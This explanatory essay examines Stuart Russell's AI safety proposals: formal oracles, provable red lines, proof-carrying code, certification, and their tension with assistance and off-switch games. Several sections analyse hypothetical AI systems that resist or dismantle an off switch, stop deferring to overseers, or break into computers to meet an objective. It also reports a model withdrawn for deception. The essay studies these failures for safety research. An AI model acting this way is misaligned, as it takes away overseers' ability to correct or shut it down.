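Russell's most restrictive proposal is the formal oracle, an AI system whose only job is to choose the next valid step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. For example, engineers could give it the laws of physics and a design for a car's brakes, and ask whether the car will always stop within 40 metres.

A formal oracle's guarantee comes from its rules of inference. If every permitted step leads from true statements to true statements, so does any chain of steps the AI picks. A cleverer AI finds the answer sooner but still can't derive a false one. Russell thinks such systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and would still have enormous economic value. If people ever had to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff", he sees formal oracles as a possible third option.

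Russell also said that an oracle can't lie to people or try to manipulate them. The claim about lying holds if the oracle's inputs are true and its rules are sound. Manipulation is harder to rule out, because an oracle that chose which true conclusions to report could still influence its readers. The guarantee also doesn't stop people from misusing true answers, such as a correct recipe for a poison. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs, as a formal oracle would, but they are mostly general models that can do many other things, while Russell's oracle would have no other abilities.

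### Red lines

For AI systems in general, Russell wants developers to prove before release that a system will not cross certain red lines, his term for behaviour that is obviously unsafe and can be defined reasonably clearly. His examples were copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on building biological weapons. He doesn't ask developers to prove that a system is safe, because he said in the talk that safe "is too general a property to define", since it depends on context and culture and has no sharp boundary. As a backup to the proof, he would require an off switch and a violation detector that nobody can remove.

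He made the same argument to a German newspaper in January 2026. When the interviewer asked what rules he would impose on companies, he first said they must prove that their AI is safe and benefits people. He then explained that safety is hard to define for a general AI system, because people can use it in countless ways and so it can do harm in countless ways. Safety is fairly simple to define for an aircraft, which shouldn't touch the ground unless you want it to. He again proposed red lines instead, and this time his list included AI systems that pretend to be human.

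Russell wants each red line to be clear enough for a computer to detect violations. Some of his examples meet this standard much better than others. A computer can record when a program copies itself to another machine, although someone has to define which copies are permitted. Advice to terrorists is much harder to detect, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or an attacker, and the system often can't tell who is asking. The rule against copying resembles the limited, hand-written specifications in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", while the rule about terrorists is closer to that paper's example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

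A strict law of this kind would keep large language models off the market if Russell is right that nobody can make confident statements about them, because their developers couldn't supply the proofs. He seems to accept this, since he wants red lines to push the industry towards a different technology. In another podcast interview, The Trajectory's *Stuart Russell*, he also argues that governments must make red lines enforceable.

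### Computers that refuse unproved software

A law doesn't stop people who ignore it, so Russell would also change the computers. At present a computer will run almost any program it receives, unless a virus checker recognises it as harmful. He wants computers to run only programs whose suppliers have proved them safe.

He would do this with proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s. The supplier proves that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never reading another program's memory, and sends the proof with the program. The receiving computer runs the program only after checking that the proof is valid and applies to this particular code. Checking the proof is fast, even if finding it is slow. As with the kernel that checks AI-written proofs, there is no need to trust the supplier. The method doesn't need a central authority either.

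Russell would build the checker into the hardware. He might also make approved software refuse to run on chips that don't check proofs. People would then need the new chips to use popular programs, which would help the chips spread quickly. His 2023 slides have the same plan, except that software could carry a certificate instead of a proof.

The technique works best for rules about what code does inside a computer. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies numbers, while the model's behaviour depends on the billions of learned numbers that the code reads in. A proof that the code accesses only its own memory therefore doesn't show whether the model will help a terrorist. Before a chip could enforce that red line, somebody would have to write it as a mathematical rule and prove that the model with those learned numbers obeys it.

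### Risk levels and certificates

In several interviews in late 2026, Russell talked about what governments should require before a company releases a system. Antoine Buteau's collection *Lessons from Stuart Russell* quotes him from the Existential Hope podcast that September, where he said "we" should define a level of risk and "require a demonstration that the system meets that level". He also described a possible future in which people use AI only as "certain kinds of power tools" and don't hand over the management of civilisation.

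A demonstration might be a proof or a series of tests. If the permitted risk is one serious failure in a million uses, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use, to be 95 per cent confident of meeting it. In the German interview, Russell said that the acceptable risk of human extinction was probably zero. No number of tests can show that a risk is zero, and a proof can show it only if its assumptions about the world are certain to be true.

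In October he spoke to The Information, a technology news site, a week after OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regrets introducing the term "goal alignment", as the account renders it, in 2014. He thinks the term makes people believe the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

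This doesn't mean he has given up on the assistance game, where the machine never has to know exactly what people want. But a proof would have to show that the machine acts well while it is still partly ignorant of what they want. In the same interview he called for mandatory state certification of AI models before release, comparing them to passenger aircraft, which can't fly without a safety certificate and long trials. In 2024 he had said that safe AI wouldn't need testing. He may have been describing the ideal design then, and in 2026 what governments should require now.

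In November Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI systems should stay uncertain about their goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). If a system lacks information, he said, it should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's. He was especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and he suggested building an unremovable lock into chips. He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model couldn't decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. This code would have to work even on a machine that was trying to prevent the shutdown, unlike in the off-switch game, where the machine lets people switch it off because it expects to do better that way.

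## Do the two positions fit together?

Russell's case against fixed objectives seems to apply to safety specifications too. People write a specification in mathematics before the machine acts, and the verifier assumes it is correct. Midas also stated his wish in advance, and a valid proof that everything he touched would turn to gold would not have saved his family.

Dalrymple and colleagues supply some of the evidence for this objection themselves. The first argument they list for taking the danger of AI seriously is that formal statements of a task tend to leave "a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". One of their sketches of a GS AI system is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes. Its specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem but doesn't mention people. Russell's example of a dangerous objective is a machine that prevents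 climate change by getting rid of people, and that plan could satisfy this specification. The sketch is only a few lines long, and a real specification would surely protect people, but its writers would also have to notice everything else they had left out.

Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a passage from Russell's 2019 book in which Russell calls "putting in values" the very mistake to avoid, because it is so hard to get them exactly right and an error could be catastrophic. The same objection could apply to a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.

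### What people still have to write

In October 2022 Russell answered a related objection about assistance games, not the later paper. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that a machine needs a rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and that somebody has to hard-code that rule correctly the first time. For example, the blogger had spent the day writing and rewriting the post, and a machine with a crude rule might infer that people like deleting their own work.

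Russell replied that by this argument computer science had never made any progress. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write down a square-root algorithm and prove that it is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of Russell's approach, agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doubted that anyone knew how to state a correct one. The square-root comparison is weak on this point because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and there is no equally simple test of whether a machine has understood what somebody wants.

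Still, the reply shows that Russell accepts some formal statements written in advance. He wants people to write a short rule, prove things about it, and let the machine learn whatever is too long or too uncertain to write down. He also accepts fixed objectives for narrow machines when people can specify everything relevant. So he can consistently support a safety specification if it covers something people can state correctly, though this doesn't show how much good the specification would do.

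### Limits on a machine that has another goal

Unlike Midas's wish, which was a goal, a safety specification usually sets a limit. But the machine still has a task, and it may do it in any way the specification does not forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI system inside the limits, so it could be a standard-model machine that is certain of its objective.

Russell's red lines don't require a full account of human values, but they stop only the harms that people have listed. Suppose a delivery company tells an AI agent to cut costs, and the agent finds three plans. The figures are invented.

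| Plan | Score on the written objective | True worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| A: break into a rival's computers and copy its route data | 10 | −100 |
| B: cut drivers' rest until crashes become likely | 8 | −50 |
| C: plan better routes | 5 | +5 |

A machine with the written objective chooses A. If its developers have proved that it never breaks into other computers, it chooses B, because the red line doesn't cover tired drivers. It chooses C only if somebody rejects B. A manager with a veto will do this if she notices what the new timetable does to the drivers. But if the description of plan A is only "obtain better route data", she can't see the harm and approves the plan, so only the red line stops it.

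If the agent proposes its highest-scoring plan first and moves to the next when she refuses, the results are as follows.

| Safeguard | She sees both harms | She misses only A's harm | She misses only B's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Red line against A | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Manager's veto | +5 | −100 | −50 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | −50 |

In this example, having both safeguards is never worse than having one. But a red line can also do damage, because a proof that a machine won't do one harmful thing gives no assurance about what it will do instead. If B were truly worth −200, the red line on its own would double the loss by moving the agent from A to B.

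Proving that an AI respects even a narrow red line requires an accurate world model. Suppose developers prove that an agent can't break into outside computers, but the proof assumes that the agent's test environment is sealed. If somebody connects that environment to the internet by mistake, the proof no longer applies.

### Leaving the content of preferences open

The assistance game also fixes a requirement in advance. The machine must serve human preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

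People still have to supply some of the content. When Gardels raised conflicts between cultures' values, Russell answered that a simple utilitarian AI could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. Somebody would have to choose that rule, and it would be as fixed as any specification. Russell also told him that "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time", which is close to setting a red line on which preferences a machine may serve.

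The guarantee also needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the off-switch game among methods that make a system safer "even if they do not ensure safe behaviour". Researchers, including Russell, have since found several ways the game's guarantee can fail.

### People who make mistakes

A person's mistakes weaken the machine's reason to defer to her in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an action worth U to her with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). She is nearly always right when a lot is at stake and often wrong when little is, and a larger β means more mistakes. The machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with its best alternative, the machine gains this much by waiting for her:

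Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. With μ = 1 and β = 1, Δ is about 0.6 when σ is 3, so the machine waits. When σ is 1, Δ is about −0.1, so it acts without her.

A machine sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. The danger is that a machine might wrongly judge an adult to be as unreliable as the toddler. The formula can't prevent this, because β is part of the machine's model of that adult.

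Even a perfectly rational person's actions may not reveal what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a machine that assumes people act as they would if they were alone. If the best action for one goal is also a best action for another, seeing that action can't make the machine certain of either goal. For example, someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee may both start by filling the kettle. If the machine considers the two goals equally likely before it sees a person fill the kettle, it will still consider them equally likely afterwards. She could choose a more informative action, as in the paperclip game, but then the machine needs to know that she is teaching.

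### Errors in the machine's own model

The proofs also assume that the machine starts with the right set of possible preferences and the right formula for valuing outcomes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example of what can happen when one sign in the formula is wrong. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer's error makes the system calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

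The faulty system assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it, and learning θ doesn't help. There is a 5 per cent chance that the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No other case yields more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it.

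If engineers hard-code the system to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. The approach fails again if the system can find a route that avoids the off switch. Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts itself down. If the reward only makes the system indifferent to shutdown, it will dismantle the switch as soon as it can gain slightly from the parts.

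Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of wrong models for future work. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could rigorously verify, in a system with some slight incentive to keep it. This remedy is a strong reason to combine Russell's two positions, because the module's behaviour is a fixed property that people write down and prove, and it is there for cases where the machine has misunderstood what they want. Russell's call for an off switch that nobody can remove follows the same reasoning.

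### A machine that has finished learning

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns what happens as the machine's uncertainty runs out. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains it using a machine that gives equal probability to three accounts of what people want. The machine starts acting on the first account, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first account is wrong. A compromise between the other two might satisfy neither, and the programmers know which is right, so shutting down and letting them decide looks better than compromising.

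But the machine could instead avoid the shutdown, find out from people which account is right, and then act on that account itself. It may expect this to go best if it is better than people at carrying out plans. Because it can foresee this from the start, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the off switch is the only source of information about the objective, and they admit that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

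In the 2022 exchange, Russell replied that continuing to run and observe is an action that people might object to, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. The machine would therefore ask unless it was certain that they wouldn't mind. He added that it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given people's true preferences a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain and while it is still wrong. The blogger concluded that the two men disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

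Russell also argued that if the machine maximised a utility function only 0.1 per cent different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit. Whether this is right depends on the kind of error. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the machine is never wrong by more than 0.001 about any outcome, people lose at most 0.002 by letting it choose. But there is no such limit if the machine has left out one of a thousand things they care about, since Russell's own argument about omitted variables implies that it might push that one to an extreme. He gave no reason to expect only the first kind of error.

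### A machine that knows more than its owner

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. Russell is one of the co-authors. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works properly on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

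| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the machine instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. She is therefore better off when the machine sometimes acts without asking, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

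The machine could tell her which code it has. She would then decide correctly every time, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed, but a very capable machine may know far more than it can explain. They also show that limited communication can make the best machine defer less, and so can giving the human more information.

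Here Russell's two positions conflict. A red line against acting without permission would reduce the average in the file game from 1.75 to 1, so a machine built only to benefit the woman would do better without it. In Carey's example, hard-coded obedience raised the average from below zero to 0.9. A fixed limit reduces the benefit when the machine's model is right, but it can prevent a disaster when the model is wrong. Designers can combine the two positions, but they should expect to give up some benefit, and proving that a machine does as much good as possible doesn't prove that it always defers.

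### Asking for help

Russell has also co-authored a guarantee that requires no written objective. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider a machine that faces a situation in each of T rounds. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through all T rounds safely. The machine never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus its own.

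In general the problem is hopeless. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a machine asks in a smaller and smaller share of rounds as T grows, its regret in the worst case approaches 1. It is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. They then prove that regret and the share of rounds with questions can both fall towards zero under certain assumptions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a machine could learn if mistakes were not catastrophic.
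- An action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The result is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe, since the machine is compared with her. The machine mostly follows the policy that best fits her answers so far. It also asks her at random from time to time, and whenever the current situation is too different from those in which she chose the action it is about to take.

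The learning can be very slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions when n = 1. When n = 10, they give a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions, so the machine might ask a question in nearly three out of four rounds. It could do better than these worst-case bounds, but a household robot would need far more than ten numbers to describe a kitchen.

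A machine can also avoid catastrophe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to earning rewards where some mistakes are permanent. In one example, a machine must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which on its own, but a mentor can show it. Under similar assumptions, the machine's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare.

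In both papers, the mentor largely takes the place of a specification. Nobody has to define a catastrophe for the machine, but the machine can learn to avoid only what the mentor avoids. If the delivery company's manager were the mentor and didn't realise that "obtain better route data" meant a break-in, she could teach the agent to choose plan A.
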